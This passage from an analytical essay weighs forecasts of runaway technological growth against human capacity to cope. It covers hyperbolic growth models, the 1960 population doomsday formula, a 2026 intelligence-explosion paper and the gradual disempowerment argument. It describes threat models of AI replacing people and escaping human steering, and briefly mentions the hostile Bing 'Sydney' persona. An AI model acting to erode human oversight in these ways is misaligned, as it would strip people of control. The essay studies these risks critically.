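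Like Price's world total of papers, Kurzweil's trend keeps rising only while new S-curves keep starting, and there is no guarantee that a sixth generation of computing hardware will follow the first five. The choice of trend is also a problem, because people tend to notice a quantity when it is growing fastest, which may be shortly before it slows. The researcher Alexander Chislenko remarked that enthusiasts had plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed, moving on each time a trend slowed.

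The claims of Good, Kurzweil and Vinge could therefore fail separately. Good's claim requires a feedback loop, which could start even after a long period of slow progress but would fail if the next improvement were too difficult for each machine. Kurzweil's requires new technologies to keep replacing old ones, whether or not any machine redesigns itself. Vinge's requires people to be unable to foresee what minds greater than their own would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in reply to Vinge, pointing out that very fast progress and superhuman intelligence could both arrive without making the future unpredictable.

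### Hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth never becomes infinite at any date, but hyperbolic growth does. The simplest case is a quantity x whose rate of increase is proportional to its square:

dx/dt = a·x²

Its percentage growth rate is a·x, so it rises as x rises. Rearranging to dx/x² = a·dt and adding up both sides from the starting value x0 gives 1/x0 − 1/x = a·t, and therefore:

x = x0/(1 − a·x0·t)

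The bottom of the fraction reaches zero when t = 1/(a·x0). With x0 = 1 and a = 0.02, that happens at year 50. The table compares this with steady exponential growth at the same initial rate of 2 per cent.

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 45 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite |

Under hyperbolic growth, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. After ten years the hyperbolic and exponential curves differ by little more than 2 per cent, so a short record cannot show whether growth is hyperbolic or exponential, just as it cannot show whether growth is exponential or logistic.

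No real quantity becomes infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone studying intelligence explosions expects the infinity itself rather than a long period in which the curve fits well. He notes that Kurzweil rejected equations that reach infinity because Kurzweil did not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Kurzweil preferred a model in which the level of technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to A·log(A). Technology then grows doubly exponentially, so its percentage growth rate rises forever but its level is finite at every date.

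### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast concerned people. In 1960 the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years:

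N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The number of people, N, becomes infinite when the calendar year, t, reaches 2026.87, which falls on 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday. The exact day was partly a joke, since von Foerster and his coauthors gave the date an error of five and a half years either way. They added that people would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

The fit nonetheless had a serious explanation. Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and form coalitions, acting almost as a single player in a game against nature, and so do better as their numbers rise. The economist Michael Kremer later found that population growth had been roughly proportional to population size over the past million years, and he explained this through technology. More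 people produce more ideas, better ideas increase the food supply, and more food supports more people. This loop held while most families lived near subsistence.

Comparing the formula with mid-year population estimates shows how it broke.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
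| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

When the day came, the world had about 8.3 billion people. Until the early 1990s, the population had been larger than the formula predicted, so anyone comparing only the totals would have thought doomsday was coming early. But the percentage growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2 per cent a year. By 2020, the growth rate was about 1 per cent, compared with the formula's 15 per cent or so.

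Ideas and food supplies kept growing, but prosperity stopped leading to more births. As people became richer and better educated and fewer of their children died, they chose to have smaller families. The world average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1960s to fewer than two and a half. A hyperbolic curve can therefore fit two thousand years of data because it reflects a real feedback loop, and still fail within decades if one link in that loop changes once people are rich.

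In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001), the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette combined population with economic output and stock market indices and obtained a new date, 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, but they called this a rounding-off of the singularity and took it as a sign that the transition to a new regime had begun. This makes the forecast hard to refute. If growth can slow eighty years before the critical date without counting against the forecast, the date is little help in predicting when anything will happen.

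### Ideas, output and more ideas

In the economic version of the runaway view, machines restart the old loop by doing the work of people. The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, that this could happen. Ideas would raise output, the extra output would pay for more machines, and those machines would produce more ideas, so the loop would not depend on people having more children. Davidson defines explosive growth as an increase of more than 30 per cent a year in gross world product, about ten times the recent rate. At 3 per cent the world economy doubles every 23 years, and at 30 per cent it doubles in less than three.

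A model by the economist Charles Jones shows when such a loop accelerates:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their basic productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. The model can therefore include both explanations of the fall in discoveries per scientist that Lem described.

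If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, growth eventually falls below any constant percentage. This is Lem's stall in mathematical form. But suppose machines do all the research, on a fixed stock C of computing hardware. As A now measures how efficiently they use it, the effective number of researchers is C·A. Substituting this for L gives:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β and exponential if they are equal. If λ is smaller, progress gradually slows. The same model produces Lem's outcome or Good's, depending on who does the research and which exponent is larger.

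Economists object that some tasks may remain hard to automate, and that the slowest tasks would then limit growth. If a project takes ten months and machines do nine months of the work instantly, it still takes one month, so the gain cannot exceed tenfold. Davidson accepts that his conclusion depends on AI being able to replace people in nearly all tasks, including research. Economists also object that experiments, construction and regulation take time.

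Income per person in the United States has grown at close to 2 per cent a year for well over a century, even though electricity and computers automated a great deal of work in that time. Davidson replies that human researchers remained the scarce input throughout, so the loop was never complete. He can point to accelerating growth over earlier millennia, but the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the figures for most of that period are little better than guesses. Growth may have risen in a few separate jumps, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, rather than accelerating smoothly. That would weaken the historical case for explosive growth, though not the argument about replacing researchers with machines.

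### The length of each round

Ord objects that equations like these treat improvement as continuous, whereas machines improve in rounds. Researchers have to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one, and he calls the time this takes the generation time.

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, however large the improvements are. For example, if each generation adds the square of the current level and takes a fixed time, growth is doubly exponential and never reaches infinity. The continuous version of the equation gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth in generations can do this only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite, as in Solomonoff's model.

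Ord thinks generation times will reach a minimum. The acceleration would then give way to exponential growth, faster than before, which would level off as machines approached some limit of hardware, algorithms or data. His result rules out a mathematical singularity, but technology could still outgrow human capacity by advancing too fast for any institution to keep up.

He also shows that the shape of growth depends on the scale used to measure it. Researchers usually rate chess programs in Elo points, and those ratings have risen by roughly the same amount each year. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that intelligence is growing exponentially, or faster, means little without a specified unit.

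### Replies to Vinge, and Nordmann's critique

Hanson, who collected replies to Vinge's essay in 1998, challenged the idea that smarter designers improve themselves ever faster. As a designer becomes smarter, the next improvement may become harder, because people tend to take the easy gains first. Average scores on intelligence tests rose steadily over the twentieth century without accelerating, and computers helped engineers greatly without making chips improve any faster. Hanson argued that a single jump in intelligence produces a single jump in output, not a permanently higher growth rate. However, his examples all involve tools that help people, so they are weaker evidence about machines that replace people, which can multiply as fast as their owners can pay for hardware.

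The philosopher Max More doubted that human-level machines would quickly lead to far more intelligent ones. People already have human-level intelligence, he observed, and have not yet worked out how to raise it much. A superfast thinker would still have to wait for experiments and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms. Computers had been in offices for decades before companies reorganized their work enough to gain much from them. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". A surge lasting years or decades would give institutions time to adjust. His disagreement with Vinge is more about whether they would have that time than about how far machines might eventually go.

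Vinge's claim that people cannot predict life after the Singularity fared worst with critics. He thought people might understand their successors as little as goldfish understand people. Hanson replied that people, unlike goldfish, can reason abstractly and can apply what they know about minds in general to minds more capable than their own. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, added that prediction doesn't require certainty, and that the laws of physics rule some things out. For example, no machine, however intelligent, will send a message faster than light. Bostrom pointed out that if nobody could know anything about life after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of bringing it about to another, yet Vinge himself urges people to choose the starting conditions carefully.

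In *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007), the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticizes a common pattern in such arguments. A writer says that "if" something were possible, "then" we must deal with its consequences now, and by the end of the sentence treats the possibility as a fact. Nordmann argues that this kind of speculation uses up scarce ethical attention at the expense of problems people already have. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he accuses believers in the Singularity of relying far too much on extrapolated trends.

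Nordmann's objection is a fair criticism of Kurzweil's year-by-year dates and of anyone who goes straight from Good's definition to emergency measures. But an uncertain first half doesn't make a conditional false, and engineers routinely plan for floods that may never come. As the evidence for the "if" gets stronger, the "then" deserves more attention and Nordmann's objection has less force.

### The view in 2026

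By 2026 the runaway view had many supporters among the people building AI systems. In August, Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that leading developers believed the technology had reached the singularity, the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. This claim is much weaker than Vinge's, since machines can speed up their own development a little without passing beyond human understanding. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in late summer 2025. They write that many in the field expect AI to exceed every earlier technological revolution, because it could automate the research that improves it.

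Some groups go further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organization Forethought, describes decades of scientific and technological development compressed into years or months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

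The most careful statement is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Davidson. Several of them work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they have inside knowledge but also a stake in the subject. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and argues only that one is possible and deserves urgent preparation.

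Their mechanism adds copying to Good's loop. OpenAI can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one set of research tasks, a system used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work each day. They allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes machines that match expert researchers at today's running costs, which no existing system does.

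To find out whether such a workforce would accelerate progress, Chan and colleagues use the returns to research effort, r, which they define as λ/β. Progress speeds up when r is above 1. They take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the three areas, however, the 90 per cent interval extends well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, so the data are also compatible with progress that fades.

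The paper's average values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6, and nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

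Continuing the same series gives infinitely many doublings in about 19 months. The calculation thus follows a hyperbola nine-tenths of the way to its infinite point, and the experience of 1960 is a reason to doubt that any formula holds that far. By the ninth doubling, software quality has to double in about two weeks, while the most advanced training runs can take three months or more. The authors acknowledge this obstacle and suggest that developers might avoid part of it by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, but they don't know how much this would help.

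The estimate of λ is another reason for caution. It is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas in Jones's model duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. One likely cause is that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so gains from hardware are counted as gains from researchers. The paper that reports the estimate discusses this as a general source of error. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would not accelerate, although a new estimate would probably change β too.

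A shortage of computing power could also stop the loop directly. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause an explosion, though they might if small experiments are informative enough. The paper calls this evidence mixed and accepts that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion. It says newer systems are probably approaching that level, partly because measurements inside AI companies show machines doing a growing share of the research.

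The authors' main concern about human capacity is that dangers may speed up more than defences. In computer security, attack and defence could both run at machine speed. In biology, defence might be slower, since a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. As people do less of the research, they may also lose the expertise to find and fix faults. People who can't absorb new findings would then be unable to check them, and so unable to steer the research. The authors also accept that change could be slower, because even superhuman machines would have to wait for experiments and supply chains, and that governments could use AI to respond faster.

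## The view that technology already directs itself

Good and Vinge expected people to lose control to a machine more intelligent than themselves. Other writers think people have already lost control to ordinary machines, offices and markets, and now serve a system that nobody designed and nobody can redirect. Some of these writers add, as reassurance, that the system cannot run without people and therefore keeps most of them alive and well. The newest version of the argument starts from the possibility that the system could run without people.

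### Butler's machines and Ellul's technique

The English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, gave an early version of this view in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* dated 13 June 1863. Butler applied Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He suggested that usefulness to people acts on machines as natural selection acts on animals. Small watches, he argued, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct. He compared the simple lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world, and concluded that machines were developing far faster than animals.

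Butler expected machines to acquire a self-regulating power that would do for them what intellect had done for people. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would treat people kindly, since they would need human help to be fed, repaired and built.

Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already enslaved. The tone is playful, and his novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that had carried out much of the plan. His argument would also imply, wrongly, that crops controlled people in 1863, since most would have starved without farming. People who cannot give up all machines can still refuse a particular one.

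In *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that the development of "technique" is self-directing. By technique he meant all the methods that people have worked out rationally for the greatest efficiency, in administration and propaganda as well as engineering. Once someone has measured two methods and found one more efficient, Ellul argued, there is no real choice left to make, and the person merely registers the result. Each technique also creates problems that require more techniques, as cars led to traffic engineering.

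Whether the choice is automatic depends on who decides what to measure. A tractor ploughs more land per hour of work than a horse, but a horse needs no imported fuel. A farmer short of labour and a government short of foreign currency could both measure correctly and still disagree. Ellul's claim is most convincing where competition forces the choice. If wheat sells at a single price and the neighbours all have tractors, a farmer who keeps horses may have to sell the farm, regardless of anyone's opinion of tractors. Where competitors can't drive them out, people often choose less efficient methods, for example when they grow their own vegetables.

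### Winner on drift, reverse adaptation and dependence

In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) examined the whole tradition of thought about technology out of control. He argued that people would still face many problems about technology's place in their lives even if there were no more technological breakthroughs. His version of the view therefore doesn't depend on growth, unlike forecasts that compare two growth rates.

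Winner also noticed that the meaning of the word "technology" had expanded. A Webster's dictionary he dates to 1909 defined it as the science of the industrial arts, but by the 1970s people used it for tools, methods, organizations and whole systems. If it includes organizations such as companies and armies, the claim that technology controls people may only mean that some people control others.

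He described several ways in which people can lose control of technology even if machines have no intentions of their own. One is technological drift, in which people introduce many technologies for narrow purposes and these interact in ways nobody foresaw. Nobody controls the combined effect, even though everyone controls their own tool. From about 1930, for example, manufacturers filled refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because the older coolants could poison people or catch fire. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere, where they would destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody who bought a refrigerator had intended this or could have stopped it alone.

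Reverse adaptation is Winner's term for adjusting ends to suit the available means. A clear case appears in his later essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that was too rough for existing tomatoes, so plant breeders changed the fruit to suit the machine, producing tomatoes that were tougher and less tasty. The harvester was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

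The growers who remained had chosen this and benefited from it. Reverse adaptation can therefore look like a loss of control to shoppers and small farmers, while the owners of large farms see it as getting what they wanted.

When people depend on a technology, they cannot easily use the simplest remedy for its problems, which is to turn it off. In November 1965 a power failure left about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada without electricity, some for 13 hours. Lifts and underground trains stopped with passengers inside. Few city governments would cause such a failure on purpose, even to correct a serious fault in the grid, because pumps and hospitals also need electricity. But governments have used other ways to control their electricity systems, such as closing coal plants, setting prices and breaking up monopolies.

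Winner wanted people to find out how much they depended on technology. Under the heading "Luddism as Epistemology", he proposed taking technological systems apart or going without them for a while to learn what they do and which ones people need.

### Haff's technosphere

Peter Haff, a geologist at Duke University, describes dependence at the level of the whole system. *Technosphere* (Haff, 2023) defines the technosphere as the interlinked network of the world's people and technological artefacts. It is a layer of the Earth, like the atmosphere or the biosphere, and includes farms, phones, schools, political parties and states. It grew piecemeal, without an overall plan. *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (Haff, 2014) proposes six rules for how such a system relates to its human parts, which the table illustrates with simple examples.

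| Rule | Content | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccessibility | Large components cannot directly influence their human parts | A rail network affects a passenger only through things like ticket barriers and staff |
| Impotence | Most people cannot significantly influence large systems | One driver who stays at home doesn't end a city's traffic jams |
| Control | A person cannot control a system with more behaviours than the person has | One trader cannot counter every move of a stock market |
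| Reciprocity | A person can interact directly only with systems of the same size | A taxpayer can argue with a clerk but not with the tax system |
| Performance | Most people must do some tasks that keep the technosphere running | People work, pay bills and repair things |
| Provision | The technosphere must give most people conditions in which they can survive and function | Cities supply water, food and medicine |

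Haff takes the rule of control from Ashby. The technosphere has kept working on a global scale for years, even though nobody understands its dynamics. From this he infers that it has more kinds of behaviour than its supposed controllers know about or can regulate, and is therefore "effectively autonomous".

This inference is flawed because one response can deal with many disturbances. By raising interest rates, a central bank can slow down every shop and factory without knowing what each one is doing. In addition, the rules of impotence and control concern individuals, and a government with thousands of officials has far more responses available than any one official.

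Haff can answer that governments are part of the technosphere, since he lists states and bureaucracies among its contents. But this answer makes his claim almost impossible to test. If every institution people use to steer technology belongs to the technosphere, then any success counts as the technosphere changing its own course.

He also describes what he calls the fundamental dilemma of the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch of human influence. Better health care and protection against disasters require ever more energy, but using more energy has side effects, such as climate change, cyber weapons and new pathogens. These may come faster than people can respond. Eventually people would be unable to adapt quickly enough to do their tasks, and the technosphere would lose its coherence. As in Lem's crisis, people can no longer absorb what the system produces, and the system breaks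 down because it still depends on them.

As a short-term compromise, Haff suggests that people accept rising energy use and that the additional energy go to sectors such as medicine and removing carbon from the air. This fits badly with his advice to abandon the idea of control, because people who can direct new energy into medicine are steering an important part of the system.

*Anthropocene Adjustments* (2016), published on the research website Discard Studies, objects that the concept of the technosphere presents human labour and its products as a natural metabolism and hides the violence involved in waste. The criticism is fair, because a mine that poisons a river has owners and regulators, and an account that attributes the mining to the technosphere leaves out the people who could be held responsible.

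Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, takes a milder position in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He calls the global system of technology the "technium" and thinks its broad direction is largely inevitable, though people choose the details and can guide a technology into better uses. Part of his evidence is simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876. Such coincidences suggest that if one inventor had given up, another would soon have succeeded, but they don't show that people must adopt whatever someone invents.

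### Gradual disempowerment

Butler's machines would treat people kindly because they needed human mechanics, and Haff's rule of provision holds because the technosphere has human parts. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that if artificial intelligence removes this need for people, they could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. The paper argues that this could happen even if AI improves only in small steps and no system seeks power or acts beyond its operators' intentions.

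The paper begins with two kinds of human influence. People exert explicit influence when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have implicit influence because economies, cultures and states cannot function without human work and thought. The paper suggests that implicit influence may matter more, but that people overlook it because they have never had to live without it.

Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. People can buy things mainly because they are paid to work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, and workers moved to others. AI might do nearly all mental work, including the work people would have moved to. Firms that require human approval for each decision would lose business to faster rivals. Once a job looks likely to disappear, students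 and employers have less reason to invest in the skills for it, so people become easier to replace. As wages shrink, most households have less influence over what companies produce.

Cultural ideas have always depended on people to sustain and spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful it could become. AI systems can write, select and spread material without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to display a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts became training data for later systems. Models from other companies then easily adopted the same manner after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the pattern spread partly because machines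 could reproduce it so easily.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even harsh rulers reasons to educate their subjects and avoid provoking them too far. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and automated its police would have fewer such reasons. Such a government has been compared with rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

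The comparison supports a tendency that has exceptions. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because its parliament and courts were well established before the oil arrived. Retired people also produce little for the market, yet politicians court them because they vote. An automated state might therefore keep serving its citizens for a long time if it had strong institutions before it automated. Norway's example doesn't establish whether those institutions would last if hardly anyone worked, since most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay taxes.

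Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let one system correct another can also spread harm. If companies stop paying wages, voters can make the state redistribute the profits, but companies can also influence voters and the state, as the tobacco industry did for decades with its money. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere, because the system it relies on is under pressure itself. If the state replaces lost wages with payments funded by taxes on AI companies, citizens have an income but depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read and believe. If citizens take more direct control of the state, whoever shapes the culture gains more influence over policy.

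The process could begin well before machines fully replace people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in the everyday use of chatbots, suggests that people working alone will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the teams perform better but their work reflects human values less faithfully, competition will still favour them.

### Who would lose power

A critique published online in 2025, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages could vanish but denies that everyone would lose power. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI systems invest it for them, and if machines did earn wages, governments could tax them. Wealth and power would become extremely concentrated among a small number of people. The critic argues that for this group to lose control too,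 the AI would probably have to be misaligned, meaning that it fails to do what its users want. Otherwise, the leaders of a few powerful states and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to reach an agreement.

The critic guesses that everyone being disempowered, with reliable AI, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critic did not measure these probabilities, so the figure shows only how the critic ranks the dangers. The critic also argues that a gradual process gives people time to study the problem and respond.

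Kulveit and some of his coauthors replied in the online discussion that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lived entirely on investments can't if she loses them. Owners can also keep their title but lose the power that came with it. British tax officials still collect revenue in the name of His Majesty, who has little say over how much they collect or how the government spends it. They also argued that wealth doesn't protect people from culture, because culture shapes what people want. They expect government AI to serve the interests of the institution rather than those of the person nominally in charge.

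The royal example shows that rulers can keep formal authority after losing real power, but it is poor evidence that this can happen without anyone noticing or fighting back. As another participant in the discussion pointed out, English kings lost their power through open conflict rather than quiet drift. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

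The Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, centres his criticism on conflict. He observes that the feedback loops in gradual scenarios all make matters worse and none slow the process. Societies in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people in the past have organized and resisted. People's expectations can matter as much as the machines. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, people who expect AI to replace them might force a political crisis long before it could replace them. Jedlička argues convincingly that the path is unlikely to be smooth, but the opponents could still lose.

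*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, offers the reassurance that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, who expect elections to continue while their results matter less and less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) provides a better test of whether a technology has detached from human control, which is whether people can still reverse their decisions about it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. Permanent disempowerment would require them to lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back.

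### One technology restrained and one not

People sometimes reverse decisions about technology, and this is the best evidence against the view that technology directs itself. Companies order machines and ministers approve power stations, and both have interests and alternatives. Writers who attribute the outcome to "technology" can make these decisions look inevitable.

Governments did restrain CFCs. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required countries to halve their CFC use and later required a complete phase-out. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation but began supporting international limits in 1986, while it was developing substitutes. By 2010 countries had ended almost all CFC production.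 The ozone layer is recovering slowly, and scientists expect it to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040.

Governments have restrained fossil fuels far less than CFCs. They signed a climate convention in 1992, when the world emitted about 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels and industry. In 2024 it emitted more than 37 billion. In both cases scientists had identified the danger and governments had signed a treaty, so ignorance cannot explain the difference. A few companies made CFCs, and manufacturers could replace the chemicals without changing how people lived. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and factories, vehicles and some governments' budgets depend on them.

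These cases count against Ellul and Haff, since a technology that directed itself would not have stopped at a government's request. They support Winner on dependence, because people found it much harder to reverse the choice they depended on more. But fossil fuel companies and exporting states also worked to prevent restrictions, so part of what looks like technological momentum was successful steering by people who profited from the result.

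Defenders of the view can reply that even the successful reversal came very late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University explained why such delays are common, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. With CFCs, about 44 years passed between the first commercial use and the warning by Molina and Rowland, and another 13 before governments signed the treaty.

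Growth makes the dilemma worse. If the number of machines in use doubles every T years and their harm takes L years to discover, by then there will be 2^(L/T) times as many machines to replace. Over a 20-year delay, a technology that doubles every ten years grows fourfold, one that doubles every five years grows 16-fold, and one that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold. People can therefore lose the ability to steer a technology even if they discover harm as quickly as before. The calculation assumes that the delay stays the same and that the cost of replacement rises in proportion to the number of machines. But rapid adoption can reveal harm sooner, and a company can sometimes correct software on a million devices with a single update.

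Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies they could change later, introduce them in small steps, spread decisions among many groups, and learn from errors while the damage was still small, since he didn't think better prediction would solve the problem. But flexibility costs money, and a competitor who does without it may win. Kulveit and colleagues see the same weakness in their own proposals. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies and states gain by evading it. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar incentive by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that refused to join.

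## The view that human capacity grows with the load

The scientists who discovered the ozone loss used instruments that nobody had in Butler's day, and the governments that responded worked through United Nations bodies only a few decades old. Human capacity had grown along with the problem. Many writers think this is normal. They argue that no individual has ever handled more than a small part of what a society knows, and that societies cope by dividing knowledge among many people, turning hard tasks into routines and building tools that find and condense information. If these methods improve at least as fast as the load grows, the forecast's second premise is false.

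### Prices as summaries

The best-known account of how a society uses knowledge that no one person has in full is *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which the Austrian-born economist Hayek (1945) wrote as part of a dispute over economic planning. He argued that no authority can have all the facts it would need to calculate the best use of every resource, as supporters of central planning imagined it could. Those facts exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by using the empty or half-filled journeys of tramp steamers. A statistical office couldn't do this work, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the shipper's trade depends on those differences.

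People on the spot therefore have to make the decisions, but they also need to know how their decisions fit in with everyone else's. Hayek thought they could learn this from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Suppose the price rises by $5 a kilo. A canner who can switch to glass for an extra $2 per kilo of tin saved does so, while a bearing maker whose substitute would cost an extra $9 keeps buying tin. The tin goes to the firm that would find it harder to replace, although nobody has compared the two firms. In terms of requisite variety, thousands of such firms have far more responses available than a planning board.

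Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, but he added that this only shifted the difficulty to choosing the experts. Choosing them is a form of checking, and prices help little with this, because a confident fraud can charge as much as a competent surgeon.

Prices also reflect scarcity rather than danger. In 1970 the price of CFCs depended on production costs and demand, and buyers could learn nothing from it about the ozone layer. A government can add the danger to the price with a tax, but the United States did this for CFCs only in 1990, 16 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. Insurers can price the danger of house fires well because fires happen often enough to count, but they have no such record for a disaster that has never happened.

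Hayek called it a marvel that tens of thousands of people use less tin when it becomes scarce, though hardly any of them know why. Haff starts from much the same observation about people's ignorance and concludes that the technosphere is autonomous. They disagree partly about what counts as control. Nobody controls the tin market, although each manager controls a firm. Hayek sees no loss in this as long as the result is roughly what people want. His argument is much less useful when the result is harmful and someone has to change it deliberately.

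### The pencil that nobody knows how to make

In *I, Pencil*, the American free-market campaigner Read (1958) applied the same idea to one cheap object. He claimed that no single person knows how to make an ordinary pencil, although American factories produced about 1.5 billion a year. The cedar came from California and Oregon, the graphite from Ceylon and the clay from Mississippi. The eraser required rapeseed oil from the Dutch East Indies and pumice from Italy. The president of the pencil company, the miner and the logger each knew only a tiny part of the process.

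Read's example shows that production can continue long after the knowledge it requires has become too much for one person to absorb. It shows less about how well people can check what is produced, because even a child can find out in seconds whether a pencil writes. Patients learn much less about a medicine by taking it, so they depend on clinical trials and inspectors.

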